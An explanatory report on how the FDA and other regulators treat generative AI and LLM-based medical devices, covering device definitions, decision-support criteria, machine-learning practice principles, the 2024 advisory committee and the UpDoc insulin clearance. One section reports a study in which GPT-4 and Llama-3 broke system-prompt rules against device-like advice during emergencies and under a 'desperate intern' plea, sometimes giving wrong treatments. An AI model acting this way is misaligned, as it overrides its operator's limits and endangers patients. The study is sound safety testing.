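# How medical device regulators handle generative AI and large language models

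## When software built on a language model counts as a medical device

Medical device regulators decide which products for diagnosing and treating illness may be sold, and how much evidence their makers must supply first. These products range from tongue depressors to heart monitors and include software. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has authorized more than 1,000 devices that use artificial intelligence. MedTech Dive reported in August 2026 that most of these devices contain no generative AI, which produces new content such as text or images.

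Large language models (LLMs), the best-known kind of generative AI, learn from very large amounts of text and write text in reply to text. Patients ask them about symptoms, doctors use them to draft notes, and companies build them into products for clinics. Device law developed around products with a stated purpose and outputs that testers can check against that purpose. LLMs are hard to review because they accept almost any question, may answer the same question differently the next time, and often belong to a company other than the one selling the medical product. But regulators review a product only if it counts as a device, and whether an LLM product does is often disputed.

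### The definition and the routes to market

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as any instrument, machine or related article, including components, intended for diagnosing disease or other conditions, or for curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Whether software qualifies therefore depends mostly on its intended use. Federal regulations, in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, equate intended use with the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labeling. "Objective" means that the FDA infers the intent from evidence. According to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its outside advisers, that evidence can be what the firm says or how it designs or distributes the product.

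Congress has excluded some software from the definition of a medical device, including software solely for a health facility's administration and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease. Some low-risk products do meet the definition, such as simple health reminders for people with chronic diseases, but the FDA does not currently enforce the legal requirements that apply to them, a policy it calls enforcement discretion.

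Devices under active oversight fall into three classes. Class I is low risk, and most of its products need no review before sale. Class II is moderate risk and includes many AI devices. Class III is high risk and includes products that sustain life. The maker of a low- or moderate-risk device usually seeks 510(k) clearance by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold. If no equivalent exists, the maker can request De Novo classification, which creates a new device type. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the most clinical evidence. Generative AI complicates the 510(k) route. Even when a generative product has the same intended use as an older, conventional one, the FDA thinks the technology would likely raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, in which case the product would not be substantially equivalent.

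### The model underneath

Many LLM products are built on a foundation model, a broadly trained model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The same model could underlie both software that finds tumor tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report. The FDA reasons that a foundation model by itself is generally not a device, because its developer typically does not create it for an individual product and generally does not intend it for a medical purpose. A company that puts the model into a product for diagnosing disease does intend a medical purpose, so its product may be a device. If generative AI is integral to what the product does, the FDA calls it a generative AI-enabled device.

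Device makers that use off-the-shelf software give up control over its development, but they have long remained responsible for the safety of the finished device. The FDA applied the same principle to foundation models in 2024 and kept it in an August 2026 discussion paper. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency expects the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device.

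Classifying software by its maker's stated purpose works as long as that purpose describes what the product does. The FDA gives an example where it might not. A phone app asks which herb and which drug a user wants to take together, then summarizes any interactions in the literature. As conventional software, the app is low risk and generally falls under enforcement discretion. A generative version, marketed with the same claims, could also steer the user toward a different combination, which is treatment advice.

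### The exclusion for clinical decision support

The most important provision for LLM tools aimed at doctors is an exclusion in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. It removes clinical decision support software (programs that help clinicians decide on prevention, diagnosis or treatment) from the definition of a device if the software meets all four of the statute's criteria. The FDA published its interpretation of these criteria in 2022 and replaced it in January 2026 with *Clinical Decision Support Software*, a non-binding guidance document. The new version barely mentions AI. It includes "AI/ML techniques" in a parenthetical list of methods, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency never explains how AI products, including clinician-facing chatbots, could satisfy the criteria. Applying the criteria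 to LLMs therefore requires some inference.

To meet Criterion 1, software must not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as an electrocardiogram trace or a stream of glucose readings. An LLM that processes the text of a radiologist's report can meet this criterion, but a model that analyzes the scan itself does not. A model that assesses a phone photo of a rash also fails, because the FDA counts any picture analyzed for a medical purpose as a medical image. In the 2026 revision, the FDA clarified that isolated measurements, such as vital signs at a routine visit, generally do not count as a pattern.

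Criterion 2 requires the software to work with medical information about a patient or with other medical information, such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. In 2022 the FDA asked whether patient information was of a type that normally comes up in a clinical conversation. It now accepts less common information if "well-understood and accepted sources" support its relevance. The FDA describes the other medical information as independently verified and validated, so a tool that retrieves passages from named guidelines is fairly likely to meet the criterion, while one that answers from what its model learned in training is much less likely to.

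Under Criterion 3, the software must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment. The guidance changed most on this criterion. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a single answer where it could have given a list of options. The FDA still holds that a specific diagnostic or treatment output fails the criterion, but it will not enforce device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider, and software that drafts a summary of a radiologist's written findings that includes a specific diagnosis. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute said the radiology example "opens the door for many LLM use cases" (Carey, *LLMs in radiology may find opening in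 updated FDA guidance*).

The policy's scope is unclear because, as Covington observes, the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate." The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) add in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency can reverse a policy of non-enforcement more easily than a new reading of the statute. They also wonder whether the agency, which took no public comment on the revision, put innovation ahead of patient safety.

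Criterion 4 is the hardest for an LLM to meet. Clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends providing a plain-language description of the algorithm, the data behind it and the validation results, along with the relevant patient details and a note of any missing information. In the 2026 text, the FDA asks for less technical detail than before and warns against information overload. It also considers time pressure under this criterion. Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because a doctor facing an emergency is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning.

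Software can count as a medical device even when its use is not urgent. In one FDA example, a program trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its users and purpose are clear, but it is a device, partly because the doctor cannot see which inputs it considered or which variables drove the suggestion. An LLM tool that links each recommendation to a guideline passage gives the doctor something to check. But the tool must still describe how the underlying model was developed, which its maker may not know because foundation model developers often do not disclose their training data.

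### Four products compared

Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025) write in *FDA Oversight*, a Bipartisan Policy Center brief, that a note-taking tool that only transcribes a consultation probably falls outside FDA oversight. If the tool also suggests diagnoses or treatments, those functions could make it a device. An LLM can suggest a diagnosis by accident. The FDA describes a summarizer that hallucinates, or generates false content, and puts in the note a diagnosis that nobody raised during the visit. The agency says such errors make the limits of the summarizer's intended use less clear, but it does not conclude that a single one makes the summarizer a device.

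A tool that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor can also avoid review, but under narrower conditions. The FDA will not enforce device rules against software that works from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values and offers the doctor several possible diagnoses, or a single one when the alternatives are highly improbable. If the same tool also takes in a scan or a heart trace, it is regulated as a device.

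Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the device definition, because the exclusion for clinical decision support covers only tools for professionals. One of the FDA's examples is software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from carbohydrate intake, blood glucose and planned activity. It fails Criterion 3 because the user is a patient, and Criterion 4 because the decision is time-critical.

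A patient can type the same glucose reading and meal into a general chatbot and may get a dose back. If the maker sold the chatbot for that purpose, it would be a device like the insulin app. But the maker sells it as a general assistant, often with a warning against medical use, and so far that has kept it out of review.

### Testing intended use against output

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tests how well an LLM's stated purpose predicts its output, using May and October 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. The opening prompt told the model to act as a decision support tool in a doctor's office that lacked FDA authorization because it did not meet the device criteria. To stay outside those criteria, the model had to support professionals without directing their judgment and avoid specific diagnoses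 or treatment instructions, especially in urgent cases.

The researchers then tested each model on five scenarios, drawn from cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. In each scenario, they asked first about preventive care and then about an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, acute stroke or opioid overdose). They ended with a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do, which was meant to get the model to depart from its instructions. They ran each scenario five times, which gave 25 responses per model for each kind of request. They then repeated the procedure with a longer prompt containing 48 examples of device and non-device software, copied from the FDA's 2022 guidance.

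In preventive care, but not in emergencies, both models' final answers stayed within the rules. Llama-3 sometimes began a device-like answer to a preventive care question and then replaced it with a refusal.

| Request | Prompt | GPT-4, device-like responses | Llama-3, device-like responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Rules only | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency | Rules plus 48 FDA examples | 100% | 52% |
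| "Desperate intern" | Rules only | 80% | 36% |
| "Desperate intern" | Rules plus 48 FDA examples | 68% | 76% |

Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with their own list of selected answers, which includes Llama-3 outputs recommending aspirin for anaphylaxis and opioid overdose, though aspirin treats neither. Some of the advice, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, suited only trained clinicians. Other answers recommended steps a bystander should take, such as giving naloxone for an overdose, but a model that followed the prompt perfectly would not have recommended them.

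These results do not make GPT-4 a device, because the statutory definition depends on the maker's intent and the experiment measured output. They do undermine the idea that a company can keep an LLM product outside the definition through instructions to the model. The evidence is limited because both models are long superseded, the samples are small, and the researchers tested only prompts, not other controls such as output filters. The 2026 guidance would change the emergency results little, because software for urgent decisions still does not qualify for the exclusion. Weissman and colleagues conclude that LLM products need better methods of holding output to an authorized use, and that the FDA may need a way to authorize decision support that is not tied to one specific use. They also conclude that the criteria for decision support need refining to suit bystanders as well as clinicians,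 because no regulatory category existed for AI tools meant to guide bystanders without clinical training.

### Products that disclaim medical use

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026. It draws on health records that users upload to help them understand test results and prepare for appointments. The company says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment." In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that this statement should not settle whether it is a medical device, because the FDA may consider a product's design and actual use as well as its marketing. They write that OpenAI knows people ask its chatbot medical questions, so diagnosis is part of the product's design if the company builds no barrier against that use.

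The main question is whether a company that foresees a use also intends it. When the FDA revised its intended-use rule in 2021, it said that any relevant evidence of intent can count, but that some kinds are not decisive on their own. Under the drug version of the rule, reproduced in King & Spalding's *FDA Finalizes Intended Use Regulations*, a firm does not intend a new use of an approved drug merely because it knows that health care providers prescribe the drug that way. The device version has a similar clause, but it would give OpenAI little protection because ChatGPT Health is not an approved product and most of its users are not health care professionals. That does not mean knowledge alone is enough to establish intent, but the FDA could probably act if it wanted to.

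Under Marty Makary, its commissioner at the time, the FDA did not want to regulate general-purpose chatbots as medical devices. He said in Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation* that if a product is "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google," the agency would not shut it down over one inaccurate result, though it would guard against major safety concerns. In Healthcare Brew's *FDA Commissioner Marty Makary talks the ‘AI revolution’ at the agency* (2026), he argued that society already accepts some wrong medical information from search engines and chatbots, and that trying to protect people from every bad answer would hold the technology back.

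Others who favor leaving chatbots alone, such as Stinson (2026) in *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win*, stress cost, access and consumer autonomy. Free the People's *Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA*, an advocacy piece, contends that a company that deliberately improved its chatbot's diagnostic ability would expose itself to device law, so it is legally safer to leave the medical performance as it is. This seems right as a criticism of regulating by intent, but it is a weaker case for no review, because a regulator could answer it by judging chatbots on what they do.

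The comparison with search engines is imperfect because a search engine returns pages written for anyone, while ChatGPT Health tailors its answer to the user's records. Martin and Peile fear that users wrongly told nothing is wrong will delay treatment. Sandalow and colleagues add that some developers avoid explicit medical claims to stay outside the FDA's jurisdiction, and that consumers may not realize nobody has reviewed the product. The agency's 2026 guidance on decision support did not address consumer chatbots. In a discussion paper that August, the agency acknowledged that some or all of the generative AI functions now spreading through health care may fall outside its device oversight but, as Covington notes, it did not say which.

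## Where Good Machine Learning Practice and ordinary testing stop fitting general-purpose models

Once a product counts as a device, its maker has to show that it is safe and effective. For devices that learn from data, regulators share ten guiding principles called Good Machine Learning Practice (GMLP). The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's device regulator, the MHRA, published the first version in October 2021 (MHRA, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, 2021). The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators align their rules, finalized an international version in January 2025. Its principles are practically identical to the 2021 ones, according to *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025), so their substance predates ChatGPT by a year.

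The principles, in IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), ask makers to:

1. understand the intended use and draw on several kinds of expertise;
2. follow good software engineering and security practice;
3. use data that represent the intended patients;
4. keep training data and test data independent;
5. choose suitable reference standards;
6. match the model to the data and the intended use;
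7. assess the human and the AI together;
8. test under clinically relevant conditions;
9. give users clear information;
10. monitor the model after release and manage the risks of retraining it.

The maker of a program that marks suspected tumors on mammograms can meet these requests, because it knows the program's inputs and outputs and can find out which patients had cancer. The IMDRF acknowledges in its introduction that generative AI may pose "a more fundamental challenge" to demonstrating performance, and that the device maker may not control the foundation model. None of the principles specifically addresses either problem.

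### The November 2024 meeting

The FDA discussed these problems at the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee, on 20 and 21 November 2024. Ami Bhatt, a cardiologist and chief innovation officer of the American College of Cardiology, chaired the meeting. The FDA's transcript, *Digital Health Advisory Committee Day 2 Conference* (2024), lists mostly physicians and health informatics researchers as participants, along with a psychologist, an industry representative from the device maker Medtronic, a consumer representative and a specialist in how people work with AI.

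The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about evaluating performance before sale, managing risk, and monitoring performance after sale. The committee's advice does not bind the FDA, though the agency generally follows its advisory committees, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting Announcement* (2024). Jessica Paulsen of the FDA told the members that none of the 950 AI-enabled devices the agency had authorized was generative, so they had no authorized generative product to examine, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024).

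### Unclear bounds and device class

Under GMLP, the maker should understand the intended use in depth and pick a model that suits it, which is hard with a foundation model. The FDA gives the example of a chatbot that takes laboratory values, vital signs and a free-text description of the patient's situation, and returns a list of possible diagnoses. The chatbot may receive a combination of inputs that never came up during development.

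This complicates classification, because the FDA cannot be sure which risks it is regulating if it cannot tell the limits of a product's output. For Class II devices, the agency can impose special controls, which are requirements specific to a type of device. It suggests that controls for generative products could include monitoring after sale and a duty to notify when the device does not perform as intended. Makers can also narrow the problem by restricting inputs, checking outputs or using a foundation model specific to one topic, so that existing quantitative tests still apply. The agency adds that generative AI may sometimes be unsuitable for the task.

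The committee wanted each submission to describe specific use cases, the care setting, the expertise users need and whether a human reviews the output. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), it also asked for any guardrails on inputs and outputs and known ways the device can fail, perhaps on a standard data sheet. But describing a guardrail does not show that it works. In the experiment by Weissman and colleagues, both models were given written rules against device-like advice and broke them in emergencies. The stress testing that the committee separately recommended is therefore more useful than the data sheet for checking guardrails.

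Thomas Radman, a committee member from the National Institutes of Health, asked whether generative devices should have unbounded outputs. Noah Zimmerman, a public speaker, replied that broad and narrow designs are both feasible, depending on the intended use (FDA, *Summary Minutes for Day 1*, 2024). The committee did not choose between the two approaches.

### Test data the model may have seen

The fourth principle requires test data that are independent of the training data. A company that trains its own image classifier can hold back the records of several hospitals for testing, but a company that builds on someone else's LLM often cannot inspect the training data. The FDA notes that even the model's developer typically cannot know everything in the training data because the datasets are so large. If they included the test questions, the model may be repeating answers from that data, and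 its score will overstate how well it handles new patients.

The committee's published advice does not address this problem directly. Aldo Badano, an FDA scientist, came closest when he compared three ways of evaluating generative AI, according to the FDA's minutes. Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) allow large comparisons but risk overfitting to particular data. Expert graders are adaptable but expensive and subjective. A second model used as a grader is faster but needs oversight to avoid "inter-model leakage," which probably means the two models share training data or have influenced each other.

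The committee asked device makers to describe the data behind a third-party model "to the extent possible," which helps little when the model's developer discloses nothing. A device maker could do better by testing the model on unpublished patient records newer than the model's training data, but it would need new records each time the developer retrained the model.

Tests on independent data can still measure the wrong thing. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School told the committee that medical exam questions, a common test for LLMs, differ from real interactions with patients. Another speaker, Gabriella Waters, said that benchmarks show a model's capabilities but not its risks. The training data may also represent the patients poorly, which makes the third principle harder to meet. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), published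 in April to build on GMLP, warns that general-purpose models typically have not been trained on data representative of a device's intended patients. It suggests further training on suitable data as a partial remedy.

### Answers with no single right wording

Testing a model requires a correct answer to compare its output with, which GMLP calls a reference standard. A biopsy can supply one for a program that reads mammograms. Free text may have many correct answers. Two radiologists can correctly describe the same scan in different words, and adding the word "no" to a report can reverse its meaning.

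Rajpurkar said that BLEU and BERTScore, two common measures of how closely a text matches a reference, don't capture medical context. His team has developed alternatives for radiology, including one that compares the anatomical and medical terms in an AI report with those in an expert's report and another that identifies specific errors and rates their clinical significance. These methods suit radiology reports, which cover a limited range of content, but an open conversation with a patient is much harder to score this way.

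Human graders can judge almost any text, but their judgments are not always a sound standard either. Committee member Peter Elkin warned that one clinician's correction of an AI draft may itself be wrong, so a robust test may need several experts or data on what later happened to the patient. Dale Webster of Google told the committee that evaluating generated text still requires human judgment, which makes monitoring slow and costly. According to the FDA's minutes, he expected a few accepted metrics to emerge quickly for high-impact uses, but methods covering all uses to take much longer.

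The committee advised choosing metrics to fit the intended use. For a diagnostic device, these would include sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detects) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). It also wanted makers to report the frequency, type and severity of errors. These measures work when the output contains a diagnosis that someone can check, but the maker of a chatbot that gives general advice first has to decide what counts as an error.

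International guidance has not gone much further. The IMDRF's 2026 draft names only two metrics specifically for LLMs. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, and coherence concerns whether the text is logical and fits its context. A fluent answer that recommends the wrong dose could score well on both. The IMDRF says the draft is not meant to be comprehensive for generative AI.

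### Varying and invented answers

GMLP calls for statistically sound tests under clinically relevant conditions. Slightly rephrasing a question can change an LLM's answer, and the FDA considers it unreasonable to expect anyone to test every possible input. The same question can also produce different answers because many LLM products choose words partly at random. The committee therefore wanted evidence of how repeatable the outputs are, along with hallucination rates, estimates of uncertainty and tests of unusual cases. It acknowledged that makers may struggle to supply this evidence when the foundation model belongs to another company.

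Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners presented some of the few error rates reported at the meeting. A panel of radiologists reviewed 3,000 reports from a generative system already in use and found clinically significant errors in 4.8% of the AI-written impressions, the section that states a report's conclusions. Common errors included wrong numbers, the wrong side of the body and missed findings. After radiologists edited the drafts, the rate fell to 1% according to one passage of the FDA's minutes and 0.5% according to another.

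An error rate near 5% is easy to detect, but rare errors are not. Suppose a company tests a medical chatbot in 300 independent conversations and finds no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives a quick estimate of this bound (3/300 = 1%).

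The result is informative, since a chatbot with a 4.8% error rate would have made about 14 serious errors in the test. But a 1% rate would still mean 1,000 serious errors in 100,000 conversations. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the company would need 3,000 conversations without a serious error.

The calculation also holds only for the kind of conversation the company sampled. If the 300 conversations were short questions from adults about common drugs, they provide little evidence of how the model would respond to a teenager who describes an overdose over fifty messages. Thirty rewordings of each of ten cases would also not count as 300 independent conversations. The graders must also be able to recognize every serious error, which again raises the problem of reference standards.

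Finally, the bound applies only to the version tested. If the company changes its instructions to the model or the developer updates the underlying model, the error rate may change, and the 300 conversations no longer establish a bound. The FDA concludes that such devices may need monitoring after sale as well as review before it.

### People who rely on the output

The seventh principle asks makers to assess the human and the AI as a team, including the risk that users trust the device too much. The committee thought generative AI could increase this risk because its human-like answers give an impression of intelligence. The IMDRF's 2026 draft adds that users may tire of checking outputs and gradually lose clinical knowledge. These problems can develop over time, so a test before sale may miss them. In silent testing, a common method, the device runs in a real clinic but clinicians do not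 see its output. They therefore cannot over-rely on it, so the test cannot detect these problems.

Kottler's figures are good evidence that expert review removes most errors in radiology, but even specialists who check such reports professionally let some significant errors through. A patient using a chatbot alone has no comparable training and often nothing to check the answer against. Rajpurkar reported that AI drafts saved radiologists time and increased their confidence, but greater confidence does not show that their reports became more accurate.

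The committee called a trained human in the loop essential to safety but recognized that training clinicians is not enough by itself. It suggested labeling AI output and telling users that an answer may not be reproducible. For devices that patients or caregivers use, it said only that "additional information may be needed." It did not say what should replace the expert's check when no expert is present. That question mattered again when the committee discussed mental health devices in November 2025.

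### Models that change after authorization

The last GMLP principle, on monitoring and retraining, fits device makers that decide when to retrain their models, but when another company owns the model, that company may decide. The FDA warns that a change in the foundation model's data could introduce bias or even affect the device's intended use, and the device maker may have little insight into what changed.

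The agency distinguishes locked models from unlocked ones, which continue to change. As of November 2024, it had not authorized any device with an unlocked model. It defines a locked model as one that does not change with use and always gives the same output for the same input. An LLM that picks words partly at random fails the second condition even if nobody updates it.

In its questions for the meeting, the FDA (2024) asked how to monitor a device that sends queries to an outside consumer AI service. The committee recommended finding out what is in the foundation model and, where that is impossible, reducing the resulting uncertainty. It said new tools were needed but did not name any. It proposed detecting changes in performance across hospitals by comparing local patient data with the training data, which a maker cannot do without access to the training data.

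The committee also saw promise in predetermined change control plans, which list changes that a maker may make after authorization without a new submission. According to the law firm Jones Day's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Discusses Total Product Lifecycle Considerations*, the FDA said it would consider how specifically such a plan describes the changes, what limits it puts on automatic updates and how users would hear about them. A maker can write such a plan for its own updates but will find this much harder for updates that another company designs and may not announce.

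Keith Dreyer of the hospital group Mass General Brigham suggested monitoring the device's outputs and separately validating every change to the foundation model. This is sound if the maker knows when the model changes. The IMDRF's 2026 draft advises makers to examine a supplier's version history, update schedule and support commitments before adopting its model. A contract for a fixed version would solve much of the problem while the supplier kept that version running.

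### Disagreement over new rules

The public could comment until 21 January 2025. The Medical Imaging Division of AdvaMed, which represents device makers, argued that the FDA's framework was "likely sufficiently robust" for generative AI (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). It pointed out that makers must already show how they control variable outputs before selling a device. It opposed new powers unless someone first identified a gap in the existing ones, and feared that outside testing laboratories would duplicate the FDA's work.

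AdvaMed is right that there is a duty to prove performance, but that does not mean there is a way to measure performance. Both Badano and Webster had described the methods as unfinished.

The American College of Radiology wanted the FDA to adapt its premarket review significantly. It asked for draft guidance on foundation models, with risk-based oversight, and for minimum standards for training data diversity. It also wanted hospitals to validate devices locally and recommended monitoring them through its own registries, so it had an institutional interest in the outcome. These proposals address the measurement problem more directly than AdvaMed's. They would still require cooperation from foundation model developers, whose models the FDA generally does not regulate as devices.

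At the meeting, the consumer group Public Citizen asked the FDA to presume that generative devices belong in Class III, the high-risk class, or to create a more demanding review for those that do not (Steinbrook (2024), in *Testimony before the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health*). It also wanted makers to tell users how often to expect hallucinations. A Class III presumption would require companies to produce more evidence, but it would also burden low-risk tools, and the FDA would still need valid ways to judge free text.

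### Questions the committee left open

The committee did not specify an acceptable error rate for any type of device. Its members disagreed about benchmarks, which some thought were of little use for models that keep changing. Some wanted manufacturers, hospitals and clinicians to share accountability. Others objected that this could draw the FDA into regulating medical practice. Jones Day reports the same objection to a proposed ban on using generative devices for unapproved purposes. An FDA official told the committee that the agency has authority over manufacturers but not over hospitals or clinicians.

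Radman asked whether poor results from local monitoring at one hospital should lead to a recall everywhere. Dreyer suggested giving hospitals responsibilities of their own, but Thomas Maddox, another member, warned that small and rural hospitals often lack the data systems for this monitoring and could lose access to AI tools if the requirements became too heavy.

On the second morning, Troy Tazbaz, who directed the FDA's digital health center, asked the committee which problems the agency should solve first. The FDA's summary of the committee's advice contains many recommendations but does not rank them.

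## Which devices using language models have been authorized, and why there are so few

When the advisory committee met in November 2024, the FDA had not authorized any generative device. Since then, one company, UpDoc, has announced FDA clearance for software that uses language models to talk to patients. The FDA's public documents on that product describe a conversational feature but not the technology that runs it.

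### Counting the devices

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized since 1995. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, cardiology for 154 and neurology for 76.

Published totals differ partly because the list keeps growing. IntuitionLabs found 1,524 entries in a version whose latest authorization was dated 30 March 2026. The FDA also sometimes adds older devices, so the figure for a past year can change. MedTech Dive reported 331 devices authorized in 2025, based on the March 2026 list, and Mesko later reported 335.

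Sources disagree about how many authorized AI devices use generative AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress dated 10 June, concluded that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any. UpDoc made its announcement on 25 June. In August, MedTech Dive reported only that most authorized AI devices contain no generative AI, which does not rule out a few that do. Mesko wrote in September that there were none, without mentioning UpDoc.

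The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices is not enough to determine which authorized devices use language models. The FDA compiles it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in each device's public summary or classification, and warns that the list is not comprehensive. It has said it "will explore" ways to tag devices that contain foundation models, including LLMs. Without such tags, readers have to check each device's documents, which may not mention the model either.

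### How UpDoc sets an insulin dose

Two Stanford physicians, Sharif Vakili and Ashwin Nayak, founded UpDoc, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). Their product, UpDoc V1.0, is prescription software for adults with type 2 diabetes. Many people who take insulin need frequent dose changes until their blood glucose settles but may see a clinician only every three to six months, so the software adjusts the dose between visits.

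According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a doctor or other provider first uses a web portal to choose the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin taken, either by typing them in or by speaking or chatting with the "UpDoc Agent." A connected meter can also send the glucose readings directly. UpDoc's cloud software uses these data and the provider's settings to compute the next dose.

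UpDoc's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, lists the limits on those computations. Unless the provider chooses otherwise, one adjustment can change the dose by at most 20%. The software can increase the dose every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. It can decrease the dose daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the provider. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan covers, the software may change the dose, or lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention. If the patient reports any symptom outside the plan, the software locks.

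The FDA's decision summary does not contain the terms "artificial intelligence" or "language model", so evidence of the model's role has to come from elsewhere. The law firm Steptoe writes in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* that the language model handles the conversation, while a deterministic algorithm sets the dose, always producing the same dose from the same data. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, similarly infers in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that the model turns the patient's words into structured entries and passes them to the dosing rules. One of the patents Innolitics cites describes such an arrangement, though it cautions that patents do not prove how the cleared version works.

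It is also unclear whose model the cleared version of UpDoc uses, because the FDA's documents do not identify it. In 2024 the company said its technology used several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM, according to Healthcare IT News' *UpDoc to develop conversational, assistant-directed AI providers*.

If Steptoe and Innolitics are right, this design avoids much of the difficulty of testing free text, because each set of readings and settings has one correct dose, which a tester can calculate. The remaining risk is that the model passes the wrong facts to the rules. Suppose a patient on 20 units of insulin, with a target of 80 to 130 mg/dL, reports a fasting glucose of 105 and the model records 205. The rules would treat a normal reading as high. If that pushed the patient's average above the target, the software could needlessly raise the dose to as much as 24 units.

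The 20% limit and the provider's maximum dose would contain some of the harm. A missed symptom could be worse, because the software locks only if it registers that the patient reported one. Innolitics also considers fact extraction the main risk in the language model's part of the system. The public summaries give no error rate for this extraction.

### What the FDA compared and tested

UpDoc obtained 510(k) clearance by comparison with d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator from the company Hygieia. Both products follow a provider's plan and recommend the next insulin dose to adults with type 2 diabetes. D-Nav patients enter data on a keypad, while UpDoc patients can also speak or chat. UpDoc also takes symptoms into account.

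The FDA had expected generative AI to complicate this route, but it found the two devices substantially equivalent after UpDoc argued that its product raised no new issues of safety or effectiveness. Innolitics attributes the finding to the product's narrow use and fixed dosing rules. That is plausible, but the published documents discuss voice and chat only as ways to enter data and do not show how the agency assessed the model.

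The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry lists UpDoc as "Calculator, Drug Dose." The FDA received the submission on 29 September 2025 and cleared it 85 days later, on 23 December. The category falls under a regulation originally for calculators that predict lung function. According to Innolitics, that regulation lacks the detailed list of special controls common in De Novo classifications.

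UpDoc tested the software, its cybersecurity and its usability. The FDA reports that patients and providers in the usability studies could perform all critical tasks safely, but its summary omits the number of participants and their results. UpDoc's own summary states that "No clinical testing was performed."

The FDA also authorized a predetermined change control plan. It lets UpDoc change default settings, add insulin products and dosing features, accept data from new sources and revise the interface, provided that the updated software passes every automated test and the dosing logic stays deterministic. None of the listed categories mentions replacing the language model, although the committee raised concerns in 2024 about updates by an outside supplier. UpDoc would need a new clearance if such a replacement fell outside the plan and could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.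 The plan treats support for Spanish or Mandarin as an interface change. Adding a language to a keypad app mostly requires translation, but a conversational agent may make different mistakes in each language.

UpDoc's marketing is much broader than its clearance. The December clearance covers insulin management in type 2 diabetes, but UpDoc's announcement (2026) described a "clinical AI platform" whose agents adjust medications, facilitate laboratory orders and coordinate with care teams. It named Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health among the first health systems to deploy the platform. On the day of the announcement, Innolitics could not tell whether UpDoc meant the December clearance or a newer one. Steptoe identifies it as the December clearance, and the law firm McGuireWoods also cites the December letter.

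### The trial in UpDoc's history

UpDoc says its platform follows a "landmark clinical trial" led by its founders at Stanford. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 39 adults with type 2 diabetes to a voice assistant or usual care. The 32 who completed enrollment were followed for eight weeks. Each day, participants with the assistant reported their glucose and insulin use to an Amazon smart speaker and heard their next dose, based on a protocol a clinician had already chosen.

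| Outcome over eight weeks | Voice assistant (16 people) | Usual care (16 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to optimal dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Reached glucose goal | 13 (81%) | 4 (25%) |
| Average insulin adherence | 83% | 50% |
| Average dose adjustments per person | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Episodes of non-severe low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

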